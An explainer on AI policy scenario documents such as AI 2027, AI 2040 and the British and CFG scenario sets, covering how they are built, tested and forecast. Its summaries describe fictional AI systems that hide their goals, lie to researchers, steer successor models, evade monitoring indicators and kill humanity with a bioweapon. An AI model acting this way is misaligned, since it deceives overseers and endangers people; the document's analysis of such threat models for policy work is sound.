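# Policy scenario documents for advanced AI: how they are built and how critics judge them

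## What a policy scenario document is

A policy scenario document describes one or more possible futures in order to inform policy or argue for it. Scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually start in the present, follow the technology for four to fifteen years, and describe what happens to companies, workers, armies and governments. Some authors tell one long story, month by month, with invented companies and dated events. Others set out four or five short futures side by side and leave readers to judge which policies would work in all of them.

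The best-known series of these documents began in August 2021 with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post by Daniel Kokotajlo that predicted AI progress over the next five years. Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He had meant to continue the story to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a single AI system that can do a wide range of tasks, much as a person can. By his own account, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. In April 2025, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, continued the story to machines far more capable than people. The same nonprofit group, the AI Futures Project, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026. Unlike *AI 2027*, it recommends a course of action. Governments and think tanks were also writing scenario documents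 during these years.

### The basic terms

Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI, or the amount of calculation they do. Engineers measure this calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *AI 2027* estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In its scenario, a fictional company is building data centres in late 2025 that could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, about 500 times as much. Compute comes up often in policy because chips are physical objects that a government can count.

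Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or society intend. Developers train a modern system's behaviour instead of writing it line by line, so a company cannot look inside a model to confirm that it has learned the written rules it was trained to follow. As Kokotajlo and Lifland point out in the notes to their scenario, a model that obeys in every test may have absorbed the rules, or it may be obeying temporarily because that serves some other goal.

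Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in August 2026 that it would also be faster and cheaper than those experts, and that nobody had built it yet. Other authors define it differently. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, extend the term to include AI more capable than all of humanity combined. Dates for superintelligence in different documents therefore can't be compared directly.

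An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. *AI 2027* measures the effect with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without. At 100, a training cost that used to halve every year would halve every 3.65 days. That pace could not last long, because within weeks the AI researchers would hit the diminishing returns that human researchers would have hit after five or ten years. The multiplier covers only progress from better methods. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current progress to better methods and the rest to more compute.

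A baseline is what the authors expect to happen if nobody adopts the policies they recommend. In *AI 2040* it is superintelligence in 2030. The year was partly a storytelling choice. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group wanted its scenarios to have different default years, and that 2030 is a bit late by his own estimate, though it is the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. "Baseline" can also mean a common set of futures to plan against, with no single default among them. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, is meant as a "shared baseline" for government departments in this second sense.

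### Three kinds of scenario, and how to test each

Policy scenario documents are usually classed as predictive, exploratory or normative, depending on whether they describe what will happen, what could happen or what should happen. The Government Office for Science draws a similar distinction between possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. Predictive documents cover probable futures, exploratory documents cover possible and plausible ones, and normative documents cover preferred ones.

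*AI 2027* is predictive. It gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal, and its story was built by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Readers can test such a document by comparing it with later events, which is easy where it gives dates and numbers and nearly impossible where it is vague. Kokotajlo's 2021 post has already been partly tested this way. *AI 2027* concedes that the post got many things wrong, but credits it with foreseeing sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Because this assessment comes from Kokotajlo and his colleagues, someone independent should check it.

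A long predictive story can be improbable even if its author picks the likelier branch at every step. If the story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Readers should therefore check what a scenario means by "most likely". In November 2025, the *AI 2027* team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI (the single likeliest one), and that their medians (the years by which they gave it even odds) were somewhat later. The title did not mean that they expected AGI, on balance, by 2027.

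The British scenarios are exploratory. The Government Office for Science offers five futures for 2030, ranging from Slow Burn, where progress slows, to Take-Off, where AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It assigns them no probabilities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set likelihood aside for a while and consider "What if they occurred?" In one of their futures, AI progress stalls. They think this is unlikely but include it to mark the edge of the range.

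Readers can judge a document like that by checking whether each future is internally consistent and whether the futures differ enough to make different policies fail. Waiting to see which future arrives doesn't test it, since nobody claimed that any particular one would. If a ministry tests a policy against all five futures and changes nothing, either the policy is excellent or the futures are too alike. An exploratory set can also miss if the real world ends up outside all of its scenarios, but this is hard to establish. The British document says in advance that the real future will include elements from each scenario, and it is difficult to see what evidence could count against that.

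The document also makes some forecasts. It includes the usual warning that scenarios are not predictions, but its key findings include the claim that AI capabilities will continue to increase and the expectation that a few large companies will continue to dominate the most advanced AI. Readers can hold these forecasts to the same standard as those in *AI 2027*.

*AI 2040* is normative, meaning that it recommends Plan A rather than predicting it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a long interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that its authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Such a low probability would discredit a central forecast, but it is a much weaker objection to a recommendation. Doctors advise smokers to quit even though they know most won't. A recommendation should be judged on whether the plan would work if governments tried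 it and whether the result would be better than the alternatives.

Nobody can run those tests without making predictions. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some writing to its successor, explains the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart the Americans when that serves their interests. American policy in the story is therefore a wish, but China's reaction and the 2030 baseline are forecasts, and they need the same kind of evidence as a predictive document. Critics who say Beijing would never sign are raising a central objection, while those who say Washington would never be so wise are disputing something the scenario deliberately assumes.

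Authors can also blur the kinds on purpose, by predicting what they want in the hope of bringing it about. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise this possibility in their notes and say emphatically that *AI 2027* does not do this. They hope its scenario does not happen.

### The main documents

One more exploratory set belongs on the list. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has five scenarios that run from a new "AI winter", a long slump in the field, to an intelligence explosion. Each has a year-by-year storyline and several possible endings. (The OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, has published a similar set of four under the title *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*.)

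| Document | Authors | Date | Kind | Number of futures | Recommends policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2021 | Predictive | One | No |
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Alexander | April 2025 | Predictive | One storyline with two endings | No |
| *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* | CFG | 2025 | Exploratory | Five, each with several endings | Yes, in the complete study |
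| *AI National Security Scenarios* | Cass-Beggs and da Mota, for CIGI | 2026, from a workshop in March 2025 | Exploratory | Five | Yes |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Government Office for Science | June 2026 | Exploratory | Five | No |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project (Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo) | July 2026 | Normative | One recommended path, with four alternatives in outline | Yes |

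A document's kind does not determine its entry in the last column, since an exploratory document can still argue strongly for policy. The British office deliberately left UK policy out of its futures so that departments could test their own ideas against them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota used a similar method but produced a list of recommendations, including that governments should prevent anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

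The documents are also less independent of one another than they appear in a table. Four of the six people who wrote *AI 2040* also worked on *AI 2027*. CFG gathered informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, and the CIGI report cites both *AI 2027* and the CFG study as examples of the genre. When several of the documents describe a US-China race or AI systems that speed up AI research, that is some evidence that informed people take the idea seriously, but it doesn't amount to several independent confirmations.

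### The story of *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, and each model helps to build the next. In early 2027 its systems automate coding, and China, short of chips and falling behind, steals the company's best model. Progress then speeds up until human researchers mostly watch. At some point the AI becomes misaligned: it acquires long-term goals of its own and begins shaping its successors to serve those goals instead of people. Researchers catch it lying about work that might have exposed it, the news leaks, and a small group of executives and officials must decide whether to carry on, with China only months behind. In the "race" ending they carry on, and the government spreads the AI through the military and the civil service. The AI directs a rapid build-up of robots,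 and once it has enough of them it releases a biological weapon that kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the United States pools its compute, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. They build a superintelligence that follows instructions, but a small committee of company leaders and officials controls it. The committee happens to use its power fairly well, and strikes a bargain with China's misaligned AI.

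### From a forecast to a recommendation

Readers convinced by *AI 2027* got a warning but no instructions. *AI 2027* says explicitly that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and its slowdown ending doesn't provide a recommendation either. The team wrote that ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, but it still leaves the future to a committee that nobody elected for the purpose. The obvious complaint is that the team warns that superintelligence could be two years off and could kill everyone, but doesn't say what it wants governments to do.

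The silence is defensible, because a forecast that doubles as a campaign document is hard to trust. The reader can't tell which events are included because they are likely and which because they help the case. But the AI Futures Project evidently felt the gap too. During 2025 it published blog posts such as "What you can do about AI 2027" and "Early US policy priorities for AGI". In another post that year, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, it called *AI 2027* a "descriptive forecast" and announced that its next big project would be a prescriptive scenario showing roughly how the US government should act, with an accompanying policy playbook.

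Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his reason for writing a second scenario was that the first had gone viral and seemed to have helped the debate. To people who would rather muddle through without a plan, he replied that muddling through may look like *AI 2027*. Alexander, speaking for himself in Astral Codex Ten, made the case more strongly. He thinks nobody has a plan for what to do if powerful AI turns out to be real, only suggestions to regulate a little more or a little less. He describes Plan A as a floor. When a politician proposes a job retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where that proposal would lead and whether the outcome would be at least as good as Plan A's.

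### Who reads them

*AI 2027* reached an unusually large audience. Rodriguez and Cox say millions of people read it, and according to Axios' *First look*, a news report on the release of the sequel, *AI 2040*, Vice President JD Vance was one of them. Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist, recommended *AI 2027* while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. Kevin Frazier, who runs the AI law programme at the University of Texas and interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, said he would assign the sequel to his students. None of this shows that either document changed a decision.

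Exploratory documents tend to have smaller audiences that are closer to the work of government. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop behind the CIGI report, and the about 30 attendees included security and intelligence officials. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government used its earlier scenarios, first developed in 2023, to stress-test policies. This is the office's own account, but it describes how the scenarios were used, not just who read them.

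The long narrative documents may not reach officials in the same way. When *AI 2040* came out, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was very confused about whom such scenarios are for. The commenter argued that politicians don't know or care about some of the ideas in them, and that much of the material is too far out to persuade people who work on ordinary politics. Another guessed that politicians' staff read them and that the fame helps the authors get a hearing, arguing that Senator Bernie Sanders would have been less likely to interview Kokotajlo without *AI 2027*. A third thought that politicians would soon be looking for comprehensive plans, and that one called Plan A would be in a good position then.

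The doubt has some merit. *AI 2027* runs to about 50 pages by Kokotajlo's count, and Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* puts the PDF of *AI 2040* at 90. The AI Futures Project concedes that a scenario takes longer to read than a set of principles, and that a busy policymaker needs a list to scan. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team moved its discussion of how to auction off galaxies out of the main text for fear of putting off readers in Washington. The staffer theory seems the most believable of the replies, though so far it rests on one Senate interview and a guess. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen.

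## Building a set of futures and testing policies across it

Exploratory scenarios are meant to help someone make a decision. For example, a ministry may have to choose a policy now that will run for years, when nobody can say how capable AI will be by the end of it. Authors usually start by listing the drivers of change and picking the few that matter most and are hardest to predict. They then combine these drivers, discard the combinations that make no sense, write up the rest as stories and show the drafts to outsiders. Policy testing comes after these steps.

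### Where the method came from

Writing futures for planners goes back to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of nuclear war there in the 1950s to help planners think through wars for which they had no precedent or statistics. The oil company Shell took up the idea around 1970. Its planner Pierre Wack gave managers contrasting stories about the oil market, including one in which producing countries forced the price up sharply. In October 1973 Arab producers cut exports, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. Wack's 1985 account in the *Harvard Business Review* helped make the method famous. But it is weak evidence that scenarios improve decisions in general, because it describes a single success and was written by the man who ran the exercise.

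RAND later developed a more mathematical version, robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In an ordinary decision analysis, analysts first ask experts for probabilities and then find the policy with the best average result. In robust decision making, they start with a policy, use a computer model to test it in a very large number of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they change the policy and test it again. A robust policy is one that does acceptably well across all the futures considered, even if it is the best choice in none of them.

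The AI scenario sets mostly borrow the storytelling half of this tradition. CFG lists several models for its scenarios, including Shell's 2025 energy scenarios, a RAND study of emerging technology, the socio-economic pathways that climate scientists use, and Kokotajlo's 2021 post. CFG tested policies using people's judgement rather than a computer model.

### Choosing what to vary

The British team began in 2023 with 27 separate uncertainties, which it clustered into five critical ones, meaning factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown. The 2026 edition from the Government Office for Science has six:

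- Capability: how fast AI improves, where it matches or beats people, and whether shortages of compute, data or better algorithms hold it back.
- Distribution and model access: how few companies and countries lead, how long their lead lasts, and how openly and cheaply others can use the technology.
- Security: whether AI stays controllable and acts as intended, and how well malicious people exploit it.
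- Adoption: how widely people use AI, how much autonomy they give it, and whether they trust it.
- Labour displacement: whether AI mainly helps workers or replaces them.
- Global cooperation: whether countries work together on AI or arm themselves with it.

Labour displacement is the new variable. In 2023 it was part of adoption, and reviewers objected that this confused how widely firms use AI with what happens to their staff. The distinction separates two of the 2026 futures, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which have the same level of AI capability and similarly heavy adoption. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment holds steady. In Transformation Economy, firms automate most of what a remote worker could do, and unemployment reaches recession levels.

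CFG, by contrast, did not make job loss a parameter. Its team drew up 25 parameters and kept nine, aiming for factors that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped some as too far upstream, such as public backlash, which matters mainly because it makes a treaty or a halt to development more likely. It dropped job loss as too far downstream, on the grounds that unemployment largely follows from how autonomous AI becomes. That may be right over a long enough period, but a labour ministry would want to compare Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy, and a set that treats job loss as a by-product of capability is less likely to contain both.

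The nine that survived are:

- economically useful AI agents
- automated AI research
- guardrails against misuse
- a method of alignment that still works on systems too capable for people to check
- a narrow American lead over China
- a clear front-runner among developers
- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter
- an escalating US-China rivalry
- a binding international safety agreement

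CFG gave each a yes-or-no definition. Automated AI research, for example, means that AI agents could speed up the whole research process at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them that way.

### Combining them and throwing most away

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 possible combinations. It then used morphological analysis, checking every outcome against every other, and removed combinations containing pairs that could not plausibly occur together. Experts voted on the 13 that remained, choosing the five they found most diverse and interesting.

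CFG's nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹, or 512, combinations, which is too many to read one by one. Its team instead looked for pairs and triplets of parameter values to rule out. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128, so each rule needs a good reason. CFG deserves credit for publishing several of its rules, because some of them are open to argument.

One rule excludes scenarios with an arms race but no automated AI research as unrealistic, on the theory that governments would not treat AI as a security priority until it was speeding up its own development. The British set includes a scenario close to this, Open Frontier, which its experts thought worth planning for. In it, AI progress slows and research is only partly automated, yet the world has split into American and Chinese spheres, and export controls and conflict in East Asia restrict the supply of chips.

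Another rule removes futures that combine a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of everyone, with an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there is an international agreement. The two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but the rule also removes consistent futures in which the front-runner is Chinese. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse. It says this was "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the list had to stay short. This matters to officials considering a ban on open-weight models, because the list omits the future in which a ban would do the most damage.

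From the combinations that were left, CFG drew about ten storylines and eventually settled on five scenarios with two endings each. CFG's *The future of AI* presents them on two axes: whether AI research automates itself and progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control development. The axes help readers to find their way around, though they did not generate the set. Two axes with two positions each make four boxes, and CFG has five futures:

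- Plateau: progress runs into limits, and AI settles into useful but narrow applications.
- Big AI: a few companies sell very capable agents and come to dominate the market.
- Arms Race: the United States and China compete for strategic advantage, and safety suffers.
- Diplomacy: a serious incident pushes governments into negotiating limits.
- Takeoff: AI fully automates its own research, and progress compounds.

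### Writing the futures and showing them to outsiders

The British authors place each future on a five-point scale for every uncertainty and then write a narrative to fit. The Government Office for Science gives these scores:

| Future in 2030 | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
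| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The numbers are rough. Slow Burn gets a 3 for access in the narrative but a 2 in an annex to the same report. The numbers are also relative to what the authors think plausible by 2030, so a 1 for capability does not mean that AI stops improving. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all software and does the work of a competent assistant on well-defined tasks.

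Four of the five futures in the table are updated from the 2023 set, with new text and evidence. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn, because the 2026 team no longer thinks AI is likely to disappoint conclusively. AI "Wild West" became Open Frontier, and the team cut its capability score from 3 to 1 so that it would represent a slowdown. AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy, with much wider adoption. The fifth, Augmented Growth, is a largely favourable future that the 2026 team added for balance. The 2023 team had left out any such future on the advice of experts who thought a good outcome would need government action.

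Take-Off combines two earlier futures with very advanced AI to make room in the set. In 2023 one of these, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, scored 4 out of 5 for safety. Take-Off scores 1 because its leading AI system has hidden goals and is already running critical systems. The British set therefore no longer has a future in which AI outperforms human experts and mostly does what its owners want. A department that worries about how those owners would use such a system has to write that future itself.

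The British futures leave out UK policy so that departments can test their own. This makes them somewhat unrealistic, as the Government Office for Science admitted in the earlier edition when it called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. The rule is also hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, including Britain, have agreed on shared safety standards with other allies, so a civil servant testing a proposal for international standards in that future would find that some already exist.

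Outside review comes last, and the two teams chose their reviewers differently. CFG convened a group of 20 experts and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation, to keep commercial interests out. The Government Office for Science thanks people from Google DeepMind and IBM among its outside advisers. Either choice is defensible, because industry reviewers know what is being built but also have products to sell. CFG's group included Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Cass-Beggs and da Mota of CIGI, which adds to the overlap between these documents.

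CFG's first draft of Arms Race ended in open conflict. After reviewers suggested that rivals might instead settle into a long, tense standoff, CFG kept that ending and added the standoff as a second.

### Testing a policy in each future

The Government Office for Science suggests three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a stress test, they test a policy against all five futures and ask where it works, where it fails, who gains and who loses. They can also add a shock, such as a safety-testing regime that fails because nobody can test a general system in every use.

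Suppose a ministry stress-tests a plan to retrain displaced office workers to check and audit AI systems. In Slow Burn the scheme is sensible but small, since few people lose their jobs and few auditing roles appear. In Augmented Growth it does very well, because oversight work is expanding. In Transformation Economy it trains people for the wrong jobs. Only half of displaced workers find new jobs there, and those jobs require manual skill, physical presence or human contact. The ministry might keep the scheme but add training for care work and the trades, and watch entry-level hiring for signs of which scenario is unfolding.

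The Department of Health and Social Care carried out an exercise of this kind. It assumed high AI capability, kept only the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. Staff looked at what each scenario would mean for patients, the workforce and fairness, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI sector to check whether the scenarios were credible. The published account describes the procedure in some detail but doesn't name a policy that the department changed as a result.

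CFG has gone further and published the policies. Its *AI Preparedness* offers European governments twenty options, each meant to perform well in all five of CFG's futures. The team started with more than forty candidates. Seven CFG staff members rated every candidate for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the futures, and each chose a personal top ten.

The first is to hire AI experts into government quickly, at close to industry pay. As a warning, CFG cites a Dutch advisory council that spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI. By CFG's account, the report came out three weeks before ChatGPT and did not mention large language models. CFG considers in-house expertise essential in Takeoff and Arms Race, where governments must judge risks fast. Governments also need it to design inspections in Diplomacy and to regulate dominant firms in Big AI,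 and it has some use even in Plateau. This is about as close as the list gets to a robust policy, because it costs little compared with a data centre and it's hard to think of a future in which understanding AI would leave a government worse off.

Another option is to pay for research that makes AI models harder to misuse, especially open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can cheaply retrain it to drop its safety rules, and CFG concedes that full protection may be technically impossible. CFG rates the research as critical in Plateau, where open models spread widely, and less urgent in Big AI, where a few firms keep their models closed.

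CFG also wants governments to protect their tax revenue against automation. If AI replaces workers, income moves from wages to profits, which European countries often tax less, and some of the profits go to foreign AI companies. Revenue could then fall just as more people need support. CFG rates this recommendation as critical in Takeoff and of low urgency in Plateau. But CFG admits that no easy solutions seem to exist and recommends only that governments draw up plans, an option that does well in every future partly because it leaves the hard choice for later.

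Each of the twenty options comes with a short verdict on how it does in the five futures. None is described as harmful in any future, and the lowest ratings are along the lines of "less urgent" or "moderate value". This is partly because CFG was looking for options without bad cases. But CFG warns in its introduction that a policy can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another, and readers would learn more if they could see which candidates failed for that reason.

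CFG tells governments to adopt the options as a package rather than pick and choose, arguing that they work as a system and that missing parts undermine the whole. But its staff scored the twenty options one at a time, and CFG acknowledges in the annex that this method does not capture how they depend on one another.

### Regret, and what happens when the probabilities are missing

One way to define "acceptably well" precisely is to measure a policy's regret in each future, which is the gap between its score and the score of the best available policy there. The rule is then to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951, and it can be used without assigning probabilities to the futures.

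The example below is invented, including the scores. A government is choosing between strict control of AI development, light regulation, and a hedge, which might mean light rules now with inspectors and emergency powers in reserve. It scores each option from 0 to 10 in three of CFG's futures. Regrets are in brackets.

| Policy | Plateau | Arms Race | Takeoff | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
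| Strict control | 2 (7) | 6 (0) | 8 (0) | 7 |
| Light regulation | 9 (0) | 4 (2) | 0 (8) | 8 |
| Hedge | 7 (2) | 6 (0) | 5 (3) | 3 |

Strict control scores 2 in Plateau, where the best score is 9, so its regret there is 7. Light regulation has a regret of 8 in Takeoff. The hedge is never more than 3 points behind the best choice, so it has the smallest maximum regret.

Now suppose the government believes that Plateau and Arms Race each have a 10% chance and Takeoff has 80%. It can weight each score by its probability and add them up:

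- Strict control: 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.2
- Light regulation: 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.3
- Hedge: 0.1 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.3

Strict control now wins easily. Nothing about the policies or the futures has changed.

A figure lower than 80% can also switch the answer. Strict control and the hedge score the same in Arms Race, so the choice between them depends on the other two futures. Strict control is 3 points better in Takeoff and 5 points worse in Plateau, so it has the higher average whenever Takeoff is more than five-thirds as likely as Plateau. Someone who thinks Takeoff is twice as likely as Plateau should therefore prefer strict control, whatever they think about Arms Race. Under the regret rule, the hedge would still be the choice even if Plateau had one chance in a thousand, because that rule doesn't use probabilities.

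Leaving out probabilities is therefore a choice that can determine which policy wins, and so is the selection of futures. If the government drops Plateau, strict control does at least as well as the hedge in every remaining future, and its regret falls to zero. The health department made a similar cut when it set aside the two British futures in which progress slows, on the grounds that the strategic question for the health system was how to use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. In the test, this was equivalent to giving those two futures a probability of zero.

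Both organisations deliberately left out probabilities. The Government Office for Science argues that, unlike ordinary risk, this kind of uncertainty can't be resolved with more data or calculation. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it so that readers would take each future seriously and think about the decisions that lead to it. This approach has some merit, because if a report gave one future a 45% chance, many officials would plan for that one and ignore the rest, even though the figure would only be a guess. But a minister choosing between strict control and the hedge will rely on some view of how likely Takeoff is, and it is better to write that view down so that others can challenge it.

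Scenario writers, or the officials using their work, can use a threshold like the one in the example to say how likely Takeoff would have to be for the recommendation to change, without saying how likely it is. RAND's analysts do something similar. People who disagree about the exact odds of Takeoff may still agree on whether those odds are above or below five-thirds.

### Where the method is weak

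Readers tend to supply the missing probabilities themselves, and the layout can influence their guesses. The British set has two futures in which progress slows, two in which it continues, and one in which it takes off, each with the same kind of chart and narrative. A busy reader could easily conclude that the chances are about 40%, 40% and 20%, although likelihoods are outside the report's stated scope. Telling people that the futures aren't equally likely would help a little, but asking each department to write down its own odds before the exercise would help more.

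The worst cases also tend to be milder in the documents policymakers read. CFG's full set includes an ending called Hot War, with an invasion of Taiwan, and one called Loss of Control, in which AI systems try to consolidate power. The summaries at the front of CFG's policy document leave out both. In those summaries, Arms Race goes no further than "near-miss crises" and an uneasy balance, and Takeoff brings dramatic improvements in living conditions while human oversight becomes "challenging". The staff who scored the options may well have had the full versions in mind, but an official who reads only the policy document is testing policies against milder scenarios. In the British Take-Off, a deceptive AI controls critical systems by 2030, but catastrophe appears only as a possibility in the outlook to 2040. *AI 2027*, which follows a single storyline, takes a similar situation as far as human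 extinction in one of its endings. But merging the two 2023 futures made the British extreme case harsher on safety than the Knife's Edge version had been.

A more serious worry is that a policy acceptable in every future may be far too weak for the worst one. CFG says it favoured robust and politically feasible options over those that suit one future or face heavy opposition. An emergency halt to AI development fails on both counts, because it would be costly and pointless in Plateau and few governments want to discuss it. But if Takeoff goes badly, a halt might be the only thing that works. Hiring experts, funding safety research and planning tax reform would all be useful then, but none would halt development. The invented hedge has the same problem. Its score of 5 in Takeoff looks respectable beside an 8, but the scale would hide the most important difference if those 3 points stood for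 a real chance of losing control for good.

Defenders reasonably reply that robust options were never supposed to be the whole strategy. A government can start on them now without knowing which future it is in, and they make stronger action possible later. CFG argues that governments in the Takeoff scenario need to have the capacity to act already, because progress is too fast for them to build it then. A state without AI experts couldn't enforce a halt even if it wanted one. The Government Office for Science also tells departments to identify indicators that would show which future they were moving towards. Departments can then prepare drastic measures in advance and use them only if the indicators point to a future that calls for them.

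This works best where the signs come early and are easy to read, as with a slow rise in unemployment. Take-Off is much harder because the leading AI in that scenario hides its goals, incidents look isolated, and attempted fixes seem to succeed. A department watching its indicators would see the system behaving better and better. The change also comes late and quickly, with AI passing human experts only from 2029. A government planning to rely on an emergency measure in that future would have to decide beforehand what evidence would trigger it, and accept that it might act on a false alarm.

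The futures also go out of date. In CFG's Plateau, American investment stalls and progress has flattened by late 2026. By June 2026, with another year of evidence available, the British low-progress futures placed the slowdown after 2028. A plateau may still come, but a policy that CFG tested against an early one needs another test against a late one, in which AI is already much more capable when progress stops.

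## Building and scoring the forecast under a single storyline

A document with a single storyline has to date its events. The most important date in *AI 2027* is March 2027, when OpenBrain's AI overtakes the company's best programmers. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain the reasoning behind this date in *Timelines Forecast*, which includes extra forecasts from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

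Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder". A company that has one can use 5% of its compute to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, with each agent doing coding work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers only coding. The AI has to run experiments, but people can still choose which ones. They expected AI research to speed up greatly from that point.

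### From task lengths to a date

The first of their two methods extends a trend that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had published a few weeks earlier. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though on few data points. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* favors extending straight lines on graphs, at least as a starting point.

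Lifland and Jurkovic began at 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model on METR's chart in early 2025. They assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Each then chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work. Lifland chose ten years, 80 times as long, because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and its human testers weren't the best in the world. Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

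The forecast added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the ones they release. A computer then drew a value for each uncertain number from its range, thousands of times, to produce a spread of dates.

Lifland put more weight on the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems, and asks when AI will match the best human at eight-hour versions of them. After that come the things RE-Bench leaves out. The forecasters guessed how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each would take:

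| Gap between RE-Bench and a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
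| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The last row is a simple sum, while the simulation combined whole ranges, so the simulation's totals differ a little. Only the estimates for task length and cost had much data behind them. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people who make lists like this keep finding new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The "Anything else" row is meant to cover such gaps, and FutureSearch allowed almost five times as much for it as Jurkovic did.

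The calendar time is shorter than these totals because AI speeds up AI research. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic guessed 5.5 times. Algorithms account for half of AI progress in their model, so under Lifland's figure overall progress would be a little under five times as fast. The simulation raised the speed gradually from its 2025 level to the level expected with a superhuman coder.

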